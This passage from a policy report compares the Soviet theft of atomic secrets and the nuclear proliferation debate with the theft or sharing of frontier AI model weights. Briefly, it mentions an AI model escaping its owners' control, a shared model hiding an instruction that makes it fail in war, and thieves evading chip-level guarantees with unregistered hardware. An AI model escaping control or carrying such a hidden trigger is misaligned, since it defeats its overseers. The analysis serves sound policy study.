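The military case was also weak. According to declassified American totals, the United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee appointed by the Joint Chiefs concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without defeating the country, and might unite its people behind their government. The war plan approved that December assumed that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe. Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that American and British forces would then have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had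 against Germany.

So the United States had too small an arsenal to win a war quickly during its monopoly, and the arsenal became large only after the monopoly had ended.

The loudest calls for preventive war came a year after the Soviet test, while American troops were fighting in Korea. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, said he could destroy Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week". The Air Force removed him from his post.

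That autumn, Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the arguments for and against attacking the Soviet Union. The case for attacking was that the American advantage would never be greater and the Soviets might soon have a couple of hundred bombs. The case against was that bombing Soviet factories would not destroy the bombs already made and hidden, and the Soviet army would take Western Europe. Time guessed that the Soviets had between 10 and 60 bombs. They probably had about five, so Americans held back partly because they overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

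The Soviet government seems to have understood the value of such doubts. In November 1947, almost two years before its first test, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov declared that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret. After the test, Moscow said nothing until Truman announced it. Gordin points out that claiming to have the bomb might deter an American attack, but news of a first test might provoke one before the Soviets had built a stockpile.

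Historians were slow to recognize how seriously American officials took the idea of preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* finds that concern about a shrinking nuclear advantage ran through American strategic planning from 1949 to 1954. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

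According to a discussion of one of his later books by Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, Trachtenberg admitted that his research had shown preventive motives to be much more common than he had expected. Richard Betts accepts much of the history, but thinks Trachtenberg is a bit too sympathetic to preventive war and too little concerned with how it differs from preemption. That difference affects how to read the evidence. The Bikini board's language, for example, could cover an attack on bombers about to take off as well as an attack on a country that might build bombers one day.

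American officials considered preventive war for almost a decade, under two presidents, and rejected it partly for reasons that depended on the weapons of the time. The fact that the United States never attacked is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

### The hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

The United States detected the Soviet test through a provisional monitoring network that had been operating routinely only since the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive. Truman announced the test to the public on 23 September.

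On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, on which Los Alamos had worked for years without success. That day he also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), drafted under the State Department official Paul Nitze. *NSC 68* warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, and called for a rapid build-up of all American forces. It rejected preventive war, both as morally repugnant and because bombing alone would not make the Kremlin surrender.

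British police arrested Fuchs two days after Truman announced the hydrogen bomb decision, so public discovery of the theft did not cause the decision, but it did add to the alarm. Two weeks later Brigadier General Herbert Loper, a Pentagon adviser on atomic energy, warned that on the worst assumptions the Soviet Union might already be producing hydrogen bombs. In March Truman approved preparations for producing them in the United States. At the time, the Soviet Union had tested only one atomic bomb.

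Estimates of other Soviet forces came under the same upward pressure. In April 1950, General Kenney, head of the Air University, complained to the Air Force chief of staff about an official forecast that the Soviets would have 1,200 heavy bombers by July 1952. He wrote that they could easily have 1,500 if they thought they needed them (Kenney, 1950).

The American decision then sped up the Soviet programme. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria, busy with the first atomic test, had done nothing. After Truman's announcement, Beria asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so in November 1955. In a clear case of arms-race instability, each government had treated the other's progress as a reason to build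 a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

The effect on military spending is less clear. The Soviet bomb led officials to propose a build-up in NSC 68, but the government agreed to pay for it because of the Korean War. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Truman approved the document only after the war broke out in June 1950, and American defence spending tripled between 1950 and 1953.

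### Stalin and the Korean War

If the bomb led Stalin to approve that war, it was also responsible for much of the spending. The dates are consistent with the bomb having influenced his decision. On 24 September 1949, less than four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung not to attack South Korea. On 30 January 1950, Stalin told Kim he was now willing to help.

Holloway thinks the communist victory in China was the more important reason. When Kim visited Moscow that spring, Stalin explained that the Chinese could now give more attention to Korea. Holloway also doubts that Stalin saw much change in the nuclear balance, because the Soviet Union had only just made enough plutonium for a third bomb. But a Soviet record of the talks, published by the historian Kathryn Weathersby, lists the Soviet bomb among the reasons Stalin expected the Americans to stay out. The bomb may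 have made him more confident about a decision he made mainly for other reasons.

The bomb played a clearer part in China's decision to enter the war later in 1950. Some Chinese leaders feared that the United States would use atomic weapons to avoid defeat. Those who wanted to intervene answered that China's alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would deter the United States.

If espionage saved the Soviet Union 18 months, then without spies it would have had no bomb when Kim attacked in June 1950 or when China intervened that autumn. The supporters of Chinese intervention would have lost one of their arguments, but they might have won anyway because an American army was advancing towards China's border.

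The Soviet bomb does not seem to have been the main reason Truman kept atomic weapons out of Korea. The reasons Holloway gives include the lack of good targets, the danger of a wider war and opposition from America's allies.

### A stolen design did not bring parity

The table compares the two arsenals. The American figures are declassified government totals. The forecasts are the ones Nitze's team used in NSC 68, and the last column gives later estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

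| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads, NSC 68 forecast | Soviet warheads, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | – | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 10–20 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25–45 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 45–90 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 70–135 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 200 | 150 |

The United States had about 60 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1950 and 11 times as many in 1954, but its lead grew from about 300 warheads to more than 1,500. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet total was probably about a tenth of the American one for most of the decade.

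The supply of plutonium limited how fast the Soviet Union could build bombs after its first test. It had enough for a second bomb on 1 November 1949 and for a third on 28 December, or roughly one bomb every two months. More drawings from Los Alamos would not have raised that rate. Soviet leaders decided to match the United States in numbers only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they did not succeed until the 1970s.

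The American nuclear advantage became more dangerous after the monopoly ended. Holloway describes a study by the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov that concluded that the roughly 1,000 American fission bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 the United States had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

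Yet relations between the two powers became steadier in one respect while their arsenals were still very unequal. According to Holloway, by the mid-1950s the leaders of each nuclear state understood that nuclear war was unacceptable and knew that the others understood this too. Hydrogen bombs were a major reason for this, because even a few could destroy several cities. Dangerous crises over Berlin and Cuba still followed.

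This supports Fearon's view that a small arsenal can deter a much larger one. It gives less support to the view that a stolen AI model would calm a rivalry by making the two sides equal, since the calm did not depend on equality. It is unknown whether a country running a tenth as many copies of a model as the leader could deter it in the same way. Nobody has shown that AI has an equivalent of the few bombs that can destroy a city.

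### How far the case applies to AI

*Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the nuclear race with today's competition in AI. In both, the United States races a communist rival to scale up a new technology, and some of its secrets leak. But American leaders in the 1940s did not expect the theft, which is the most important difference for this report's question. They learned of the Soviet bomb in September 1949 and of most of the spying in 1950. The case is therefore better evidence about leaks and their discovery than about two governments that both expect theft.

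The American monopoly partly tests how a leading state behaves when it expects to lose its advantage. Most American officials expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually, and a leading state's motive for preventive attack depends on the coming loss of its advantage, whatever the cause. The United States did not act on that motive, but its officials kept thinking they had several years left. Five years was a popular forecast in 1945 and was still popular in 1948. A president who expected a rival to copy a decisive AI model within weeks would not have that much time.

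The laggard's side is also a poor test of the argument that theft adds stability by preventing the laggard from attacking. Stalin knew how well his spies were doing but did not rely on them. Two weeks after Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme, and he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. He also did not think war with the United States was imminent, and he had no realistic way to attack Los Alamos, so the theft can hardly have prevented a Soviet attack.

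A country that steals a model needs chips to use it, just as the Soviet Union needed plutonium to use a stolen bomb design, but the delay is much shorter. The Soviet Union took almost four years to build and test a bomb from the design Beria received, whereas China already has data centres. A stolen model would also lose its value faster, since a bomb of the 1945 type could still destroy a city in 1955.

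Two of the restraints on the United States during its monopoly would be weaker today. The Americans had few bombs then, but a company that finishes a model can run many copies at once on the chips it already owns, so a government could use its advantage immediately. Preventive war in the 1940s also meant burning Soviet cities, and a president unwilling to do that might be much less reluctant to disable a Chinese data centre with a cyberattack. But China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do during the monopoly, and this is a strong restraint.

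Discovery would probably be harder with AI, because running a stolen model releases nothing like the radioactive debris that American aircraft collected after the Soviet test.

The American nuclear monopoly ended years earlier than the United States expected, partly because of theft, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war with each other. People who think theft makes competition more stable can fairly cite this outcome. Sakharov later defended his work on Soviet nuclear weapons by arguing that the world is safer with more than one nuclear power. But the outcome doesn't show that theft kept the peace, because the United States had also refrained from attacking the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb.

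The arms race offers good evidence that leaks can be destabilizing. The early Soviet test prompted the American decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and calls for preventive war grew louder once the American advantage was visibly shrinking. But espionage does not account for the whole American build-up, since the Korean War prompted most of the spending, and the war itself should not be treated as a result of espionage.

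The view that theft changes little fits the warhead figures best and the timing less well. Saving 18 months made no lasting difference to the size of the arsenals, but it may have given the Soviet Union a bomb before the Korean War instead of during it. Chinese leaders were deciding during that war whether to fight the United States.

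## What the spread of nuclear weapons suggests about the spread of frontier AI

Other countries built the bomb after the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1981 there were seven nuclear states, counting India and Israel, and political scientists were arguing about whether each new one made war more or less likely. The best-known debate is between Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. Waltz's optimism depends on particular features of nuclear weapons, and Sagan's pessimism depends on features of the organisations that run them. Applying their arguments to frontier AI therefore requires asking whether the technology and the organisations that run it share those features.

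### Why more owners might be safer

Waltz's case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) starts from how governments decide whether to fight. With conventional weapons, they have to guess who will win, and they are often too optimistic. In 1914, France and Germany both hoped for victory, though they thought their forces were about evenly matched. A government facing nuclear weapons has an easier calculation. It may not know whether it would lose two cities or ten, but hardly any prize is worth losing even two, so a large error in its estimate doesn't change the decision.

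A few bombs are enough to deter an attack, because an attacker can hardly be sure of destroying every one, as Fearon also argues. In 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz imagines a poor country that deploys ten real weapons and ten dummies and lets its enemies suspect that it has more. The country only has to convince them that it might retaliate.

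Nuclear missiles also stay useful when a rival builds better ones. The Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete because battleships fight each other, which missiles don't do. A Soviet missile could destroy Chicago even if American missiles were better. Waltz concludes that a state able to retaliate can ignore most of what its rival builds, and he expected new nuclear states to spend less on arms, including conventional ones. His prediction about conventional arms is doubtful. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models wars that might turn nuclear by accident and finds that deterrence may require larger conventional forces because of this risk.

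Waltz attached three conditions to his argument. Part of a country's nuclear force must appear able to survive an attack, the country must not have to fire early on what could be a false alarm, and the weapons must be protected against accidental or unauthorized use. He also thought nuclear weapons should spread slowly, so that governments had time to learn to live with them, and he did not want the United States to promote their spread.

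### Why organisations might get in the way

In *More Will Be Worse*, a revision of a 1994 article, Sagan replies that Waltz works out what sensible states should do and then predicts that real states will do it. He argues that armed forces are large organisations that follow routines, protect their budgets and tend to learn only after something has gone wrong. Most of his evidence comes from the United States, which he considers a hard test for his theory because its officers are professional and under strong civilian control.

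Sagan argues that officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war, partly because their training directs them to military victory and leaves the aftermath to politicians. Some American officers kept proposing it well after the Soviet Union had the bomb. In 1953 and 1954 the Air War College produced a study called Project Control, which suggested taking over Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow left Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. Waltz had expected even a rudimentary arsenal to end such ideas. Civilian presidents rejected these proposals, but Sagan doubts that civilians will be in charge in every new nuclear state.

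Military services may also neglect to protect their own weapons, because shelters and hiding places take money they would rather spend on aircraft and missiles. US Navy leaders resisted the submarine-launched missiles that later became the safest part of the American arsenal. The Soviet Navy had submarines with such missiles in the Pacific, but it sent unencrypted messages about them through an undersea cable and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, which let the US Navy trail each of these submarines with one of its own. The Soviet staff believed the cable was secure until a spy told Moscow that it was not.

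Sagan's most disturbing examples are accidents. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American air defence headquarters heard that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because a radar operator had loaded a test tape. The Strategic Air Command also kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether there had been an attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed near the base with hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been, the safety measure itself would have falsely confirmed a Soviet strike.

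Sagan draws on Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*. Perrow expects serious accidents sooner or later in any system whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and too fast for anyone to step in. Waltz's supporters can fairly point out that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion. But the incidents show that American safety depended on more than the government's interest in being careful.

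### What pairs of nuclear states have done

An intermediate position is the *stability–instability paradox*, which Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested this on pairs of states from across the international system. He found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that both took more risks in lesser disputes. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

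According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. They attributed this implausibly large effect to a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that these pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars and were neither more nor less aggressive at low levels of conflict.

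The historical record contains too few cases to establish a figure like 2.7 million. In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) count 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, which provide 1,115 pair-years (one pair observed for one year). Even if none of these pairs had fought a war, the true rate could be as high as one war in about 370 pair-years, at the 95% confidence level. The small sample also means that Bell and Miller's failure to find a significant effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

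On Bailo and Goldsmith's measure of conflict, where the highest score in the data is 7, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01. This gap is weak evidence against Waltz, because most non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. Among the nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict. If we multiply each pair's average by its number of years, five pairs account for roughly 86% of the total, and India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter. The United States and China had the second-highest average, at 1.09.

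Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three rivalries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They used data from other pairs of states to estimate what would have happened in each rivalry without nuclear weapons, then compared the estimates with what did happen. Only one case fitted the paradox. Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear weapons make the states that have them bolder. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, but *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reanalysis of their data, finds that this result is fragile and that the deterrent effect is robust. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the mixed results to researchers overlooking indirect conflict, which would include supporting another group's fighters. Statistics on interstate disputes might similarly miss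 much of the harm from stolen AI if states used it through private hackers.

### The border clashes of 1969 and the Kargil war

War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counted only two cases in which the forces of two nuclear states had fought each other.

In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops clashed along their border. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier but did not have a secure second strike until the early 1980s, so its arsenal was the kind that worries Sagan. The Soviet air force went on alert and practised bombing runs against targets built to look like Chinese nuclear sites. The Politburo did not approve an attack, partly, in Sagan's account, because the United States alerted its own nuclear forces and Moscow had to consider that the Americans might oppose an attack.

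Waltz thinks the chance that a few Chinese missiles would get through was enough to deter Moscow, because nothing it could gain was worth losing Vladivostok. The outcome is consistent with that, but China's weapons did not prevent the fighting or Soviet preparations to destroy them, and Moscow's restraint was partly due to a third country. It is hard to see who would have that influence in a confrontation between the United States and China.

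The Kargil war came a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. In May 1998, India tested five and Pakistan claimed to have tested six, according to Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*. Pakistan then secretly moved a sizable force into mountain outposts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Indian soldiers, supported by air strikes, spent weeks climbing cliffs to retake the outposts. More than 1,000 people died, which makes Kargil a war by the usual definition, but India did not carry the fighting across the line.

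Pakistan's bomb seems to have emboldened it to attack and made India hold back, which fits the paradox, but both claims are disputed. War on the Rocks denies that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan. Pakistan had also begun supporting an insurgency in Kashmir in 1987, three years before it became a nuclear power by Bailo and Goldsmith's count. Ganguly argues in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* that nuclear weapons were critical to India's restraint, but the Indian army chief of the time attributed it to political leaders' desire for international support. CISAC's *Conditional restraint* also rejects nuclear deterrence as the explanation. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence can't settle the matter.

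India and Pakistan had further military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* argues that deterrence helped keep these crises from becoming full-scale wars. This record reasonably supports the claim that nuclear rivals avoid all-out war, but it gives no reason to expect them to avoid smaller military confrontations.

### The optimists' conditions and AI

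| What optimism needs | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few owners, joining slowly | Seven states in 35 years | Few at the frontier, many within months |
| Forces that survive an attack | Easy to hide and move | Weights are easy to hide, data centres are not |
| Use mainly for retaliation | Unused in war since 1945 | In daily use, for attack among other things |
| Clear ownership | Few suspects | Clear only if states know who has a copy |
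| Central control | Few people can order a launch | Many users, and models that may act on their own |

Waltz's argument relies most on nuclear weapons being useful mainly for retaliation, and this is where AI differs most. A nuclear weapon can deter an attack without being used, whereas a model is useful only when someone runs it. A government can use the same model to guard its own networks and to search for flaws in a rival's, and a better model may find flaws that an older one missed. That makes AI more like the Dreadnought than like a missile. A state can't settle for the model it has and ignore what its rival builds, so a laggard that steals one model has to keep stealing or building. It doesn't get the lasting security that Waltz thought a small nuclear arsenal could give a weak state.

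But the United States and China already have nuclear arsenals. Unless AI makes those arsenals vulnerable, Waltz's optimism about great-power war still applies, regardless of which country has the better model. A stolen model matters more in the smaller conflicts that the paradox describes, such as hacking campaigns.

Stolen weights are easier to protect from attack than the chips needed to run them. A thief can store copies on disks in a dozen places, and no attacker could be sure of destroying them all, but the thief can't use those copies to retaliate without chips. The laggard could perhaps keep a small hidden data centre, much as a small nuclear power might hide ten warheads among ten dummies. That would deter an attack only if a limited number of running copies could do terrible damage afterwards, which nobody has demonstrated.

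Readers who share Sagan's concerns about central control should worry more about AI than about nuclear weapons. Sagan wants nuclear states to store warheads apart from the missiles that carry them. No one can store the parts of a model separately and still use it, and a government that relies on a model will probably have thousands of people and programs using it at once. AI agents that act on each other's output within seconds also come close to Perrow's description of a system prone to accidents.

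The model itself could also escape control. Waltz says that owners will take good care of their nuclear weapons because they have every incentive to. Owners of AI models would have the same incentive, but that is not enough if they don't know how to make a model safe. Deterrence wouldn't work on an escaped model either, because it has no cities to lose as a government does.

### Two owners or twenty

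If only two great powers have a stolen model, some of the pessimists' worries are fairly mild. Both countries have handled nuclear weapons for decades, and neither resembles the poor or unstable new nuclear states that concern Sagan most. Blame would also be easier to assign. Waltz argues that no government would dare to fire a nuclear weapon anonymously, because it might be identified. Likewise, if Beijing found that someone had used the model to attack a Chinese power grid, and could rule out its own copies, it would have only one other owner to suspect.

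But this requires both sides to know about the theft. Suppose China uses the stolen model to attack an American port, and Washington doesn't know China has it. American investigators who recognise the model might look for a disloyal employee, or conclude that their own AI has escaped.

Sagan's warnings about secrecy apply from the first theft. He expects covert nuclear programmes to be less safe because few people check the work and engineers can't fully test the weapons. South African engineers who examined their country's first, untested device found it fell short of the safety standards they were then developing. A state hiding a stolen model could test it in private, but it could not ask the developer about known faults or invite outside researchers to look for new ones.

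Sharing a model also creates a danger that nuclear rivals don't have. Sagan warns that back-up systems can contain hidden faults that cause all the systems to fail together. If American and Chinese forces both used versions of the same model to interpret radar, an unusual pattern might fool both at once, and each side could believe the other was attacking. The laggard could reduce this risk by retraining its copy or by not using it to warn of attacks.

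The number of owners matters most for accidents. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Suppose each owner of a dangerous model has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others (an invented figure). With *n* owners, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

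1 − 0.995^(10*n*).

The chance of a catastrophe would be about 5% with one owner, 10% with two and 63% with twenty. A theft by one great power would double the risk, and further spread could make a catastrophe more likely than not.

Twenty owners would also form 190 pairs, whereas two owners form only one. If these pairs resembled the nuclear pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, most would have little or no conflict, so the danger of war would rise less than 190-fold. Assigning blame for an anonymous attack would still be harder, because the victim would have 19 suspects, and more if criminals had copies too.

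Even Waltz, who was optimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, called its slow pace fortunate and thought it would be surprising if the number of nuclear states doubled from seven within ten years. His optimism doesn't extend to spread as fast as that of frontier AI. The best open-weight model, which anyone with enough chips can run, is now about three months behind the best public closed model.

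## Tolerating leakage or sharing capability on purpose

If a dangerous model is safer with two owners than with twenty, it matters how the second owner gets it. A leading state that wanted its rival to stay close in capability could guard its laboratories loosely and let the rival steal the model, which is roughly what the argument against superpower-proof security implies. It could also hand over the model, give the rival supervised access, or share only the knowledge needed to run such models safely.

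### Theft and sharing compared

| | Tolerated theft | Handing over the weights | Supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model | Any state able to break in | The state the leader chooses, and anyone who steals from it | Approved users in that state |
| Safety | The thief can remove safeguards and gets little advice | The recipient can remove safeguards but can get advice | The leader's safeguards stay on |
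| Timing | When the thief succeeds | When the leader decides | When the leader decides |
| Do both sides know? | Often only the thief | Yes | Yes |
| Can the leader take it back? | No | No | Yes |
| Politics at home | Deniable until discovered | Public and unpopular | Public but easier to defend |

With moderate security, the leader can tolerate theft somewhat selectively, since defences that stop criminals may not stop a great power. But it can't choose which great power gets in, because Russian spies could exploit the same weakness as Chinese ones.

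The timing of a transfer affects its safety. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and needs until May to test it. A thief who copies it in January gets a model whose faults nobody has found yet. If the leader shares it in May, it can include the test results and a list of known faults, and its engineers can answer questions. But the laggard has to trust the leader to share it in May, and the leader might keep finding reasons to delay.

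Sharing a model openly avoids the uncertainty that follows a secret theft, but the laggard may doubt that it has received the same model the leader uses. The shared model could be an older version or contain a hidden instruction that makes it fail in a war. A thief has less reason to worry about this if it copied the files that the leader's own staff use.

As a compromise, the leader could give the laggard supervised access to the model, which would let the leader watch for misuse and cut the laggard off. But the leader would do so in a confrontation, when the laggard would need the model most. A laggard that foresees this gets little reassurance from access and has good reason to keep stealing. For the model to balance power during a crisis, the laggard needs the weights on chips it controls.

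An American president can tolerate theft by neglecting security, without a vote in Congress. Giving a frontier model to China would take a public decision and probably compensation for the company that owns the model. But if voters learned that their government had let China steal the model, the president might have to retaliate, even though the theft had suited the government.

### Offers to share in the nuclear age

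In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before using it, but not to hand over the design. He expected Soviet physicists to build a bomb eventually, and hoped that early openness would create enough trust for an agreement on international control. Bohr made his case to Churchill in May and to Roosevelt in August. In September the two leaders decided to keep the project secret and have Bohr's activities investigated, in case he leaked anything to the Russians.

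Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so he had the information Bohr wanted to give him, along with proof that his allies were hiding it. Bohr wanted to share it to build trust, but learning it through spies destroyed Stalin's trust in his allies.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a formal American offer to the United Nations. Under his plan, an international authority would control uranium mines and any plant able to make bomb material, inspect every country, and spread peaceful nuclear technology. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition prevented its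 adoption.

Espionage had left the Soviet Union with less to gain from Baruch's promise of shared knowledge, since Beria had received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb eight months earlier. Stalin would probably have refused anyway, because Baruch's proposal required him to admit inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs.

Washington was more successful at sharing ways to control nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent detonation without a code. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. In the 1970s American officials secretly advised France on its weapons, sometimes only by telling French designers whether their approach was right.

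Even this kind of sharing had limits. In the 1990s the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for help with such locks because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but did not provide the locks. Pakistani officials suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. A Chinese general offered an American AI model would have the same suspicion.

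Ronald Reagan went furthest in offering to share a capability with a rival. After announcing his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983, he repeatedly said he would share it with the Soviet Union, so that neither side would have to fear the other's shield. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, attacked the idea of giving Moscow America's most advanced technology. When Reagan repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union dairy equipment. The summit ended without an agreement, and the United States never built a working shield.

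An American promise to share superintelligence would meet the same reply today, with chips in place of dairy equipment.

### Restraint and reassurance

A leader that won't share its model can still try to convince its rival that it won't abuse the lead. *Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, examines how the United States could do this if it alone had very powerful AI. The paper proposes that Washington keep the AI but give up the option of using it to threaten another country's survival.

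Ordinary promises may fail because a dominant country could ignore the penalty for breaking them (the paper's *power shift problem*) and because leaders and their aims change (its *type shift problem*).

It then considers two kinds of remedy. *Costly signals* are steps that a state with aggressive plans would lose too much by faking. Beijing would learn little if the United States cancelled a $10 billion weapons programme to show goodwill, because a government planning to dominate the world would willingly pay $10 billion to look harmless until it was ready. The paper therefore argues that penalties the United States would suffer for breaking its word are more promising, though they would have to be enormous.

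*Foreclosure guarantees* go further and make domination very difficult or impossible even for a government that wants it. The paper's nearer-term measures include writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, diplomacy, hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities, and changes to war powers and to rules on staff and secret programmes. Its more speculative mechanisms include escrow, which ordinarily means leaving something valuable with a third party. Applied to weights, that could mean a neutral body holding a copy of the leader's model and releasing it to the laggard if the leader broke its promise. The laggard would then have less need to steal the model in advance, provided it trusted the neutral body to act in a crisis.

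The more the laggard doubts that AI will give its rival a decisive advantage, the less reassurance it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it to threaten China's survival. The overall danger is then 12.5%. If Beijing would risk war over any danger above 10%, Washington could get under that threshold by reducing the last probability to below 40%. If Beijing were certain about the first two, Washington would have to reduce the last to below 10%. Expected theft of model weights lowers the second probability, because the United States would be less likely to hold the advantage alone.

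Although companies build the models, the paper aims these promises at the American government because it can buy what the companies make, and because foreign governments may assume close ties between the two even where few exist. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google-owned DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers rewarding a rival as well as reassuring it. He compares a state considering an attack to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought peace would be worse. The leading state can therefore prevent an attack by making peace more attractive to its rival. Mueller's options include joint AI development and technology exchange between American and Chinese firms, greater transparency, and deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure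 open to attack. Even an international project that excluded China might reassure Beijing if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain Washington.

Mueller doubts that rewards would have much effect between the United States and China soon, because reputations change slowly and suspicious officials can always find some action that confirms their fears. He also says that rewards work best if they are continuous, depend on good behaviour, and leave neither side much reason to cheat. Handing over weights falls far short of these conditions, since the laggard keeps the whole reward even if it behaves badly the next day. Supplying computing power or regular access to new models meets them, but brings back the problem of the cut-off.

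### Guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, look for promises that neither government could easily break. They propose adding a small *guarantee processor* to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor can prove to outsiders what the chip has done, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules.

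They discuss using such chips to guarantee a balance of power or to protect countries' sovereignty. A balance-of-power guarantee might, for example, stop either side from using more than an agreed share of the world's AI chips to train a single model. A sovereignty guarantee, in effect a promise of non-aggression, might allow a data centre to run a powerful model only after tests showed that the model refused to help attack another state's nuclear forces. Neither guarantee would require the leader to give its weights away. The first would limit the size of its lead, and the second would limit only how it could use that lead.

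Both sides would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie say commercial designs probably aren't secure enough, and that a spy agency could hide a weakness even in a published design. The two sides could design a new processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each chip could carry two processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their outputs disagreed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, using two processors raises overhead from 5% to 10%, which seems a small expense if the guarantee works.

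An international body would also oversee the factories and take random samples of finished devices apart. If inspectors test a share *p* of all devices and a cheat has slipped in *n* bad ones, the chance that they test at least one bad device is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of picking at least one bad device if there are 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there is one. Sampling is therefore a useful check on a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because it would have to compromise many chips. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single compromised device may be enough to get a powerful model out. Their system has other layers of protection, including factory inspections and searches by intelligence agencies, but it is better suited to stopping secret training than theft.

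A thief could run the stolen model on older chips that have no guarantee processor, so the proposal includes a registry of such chips. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to remain. These amounts may not affect the overall balance of power but could be enough for a hacking campaign.

### A cartel of states and firms

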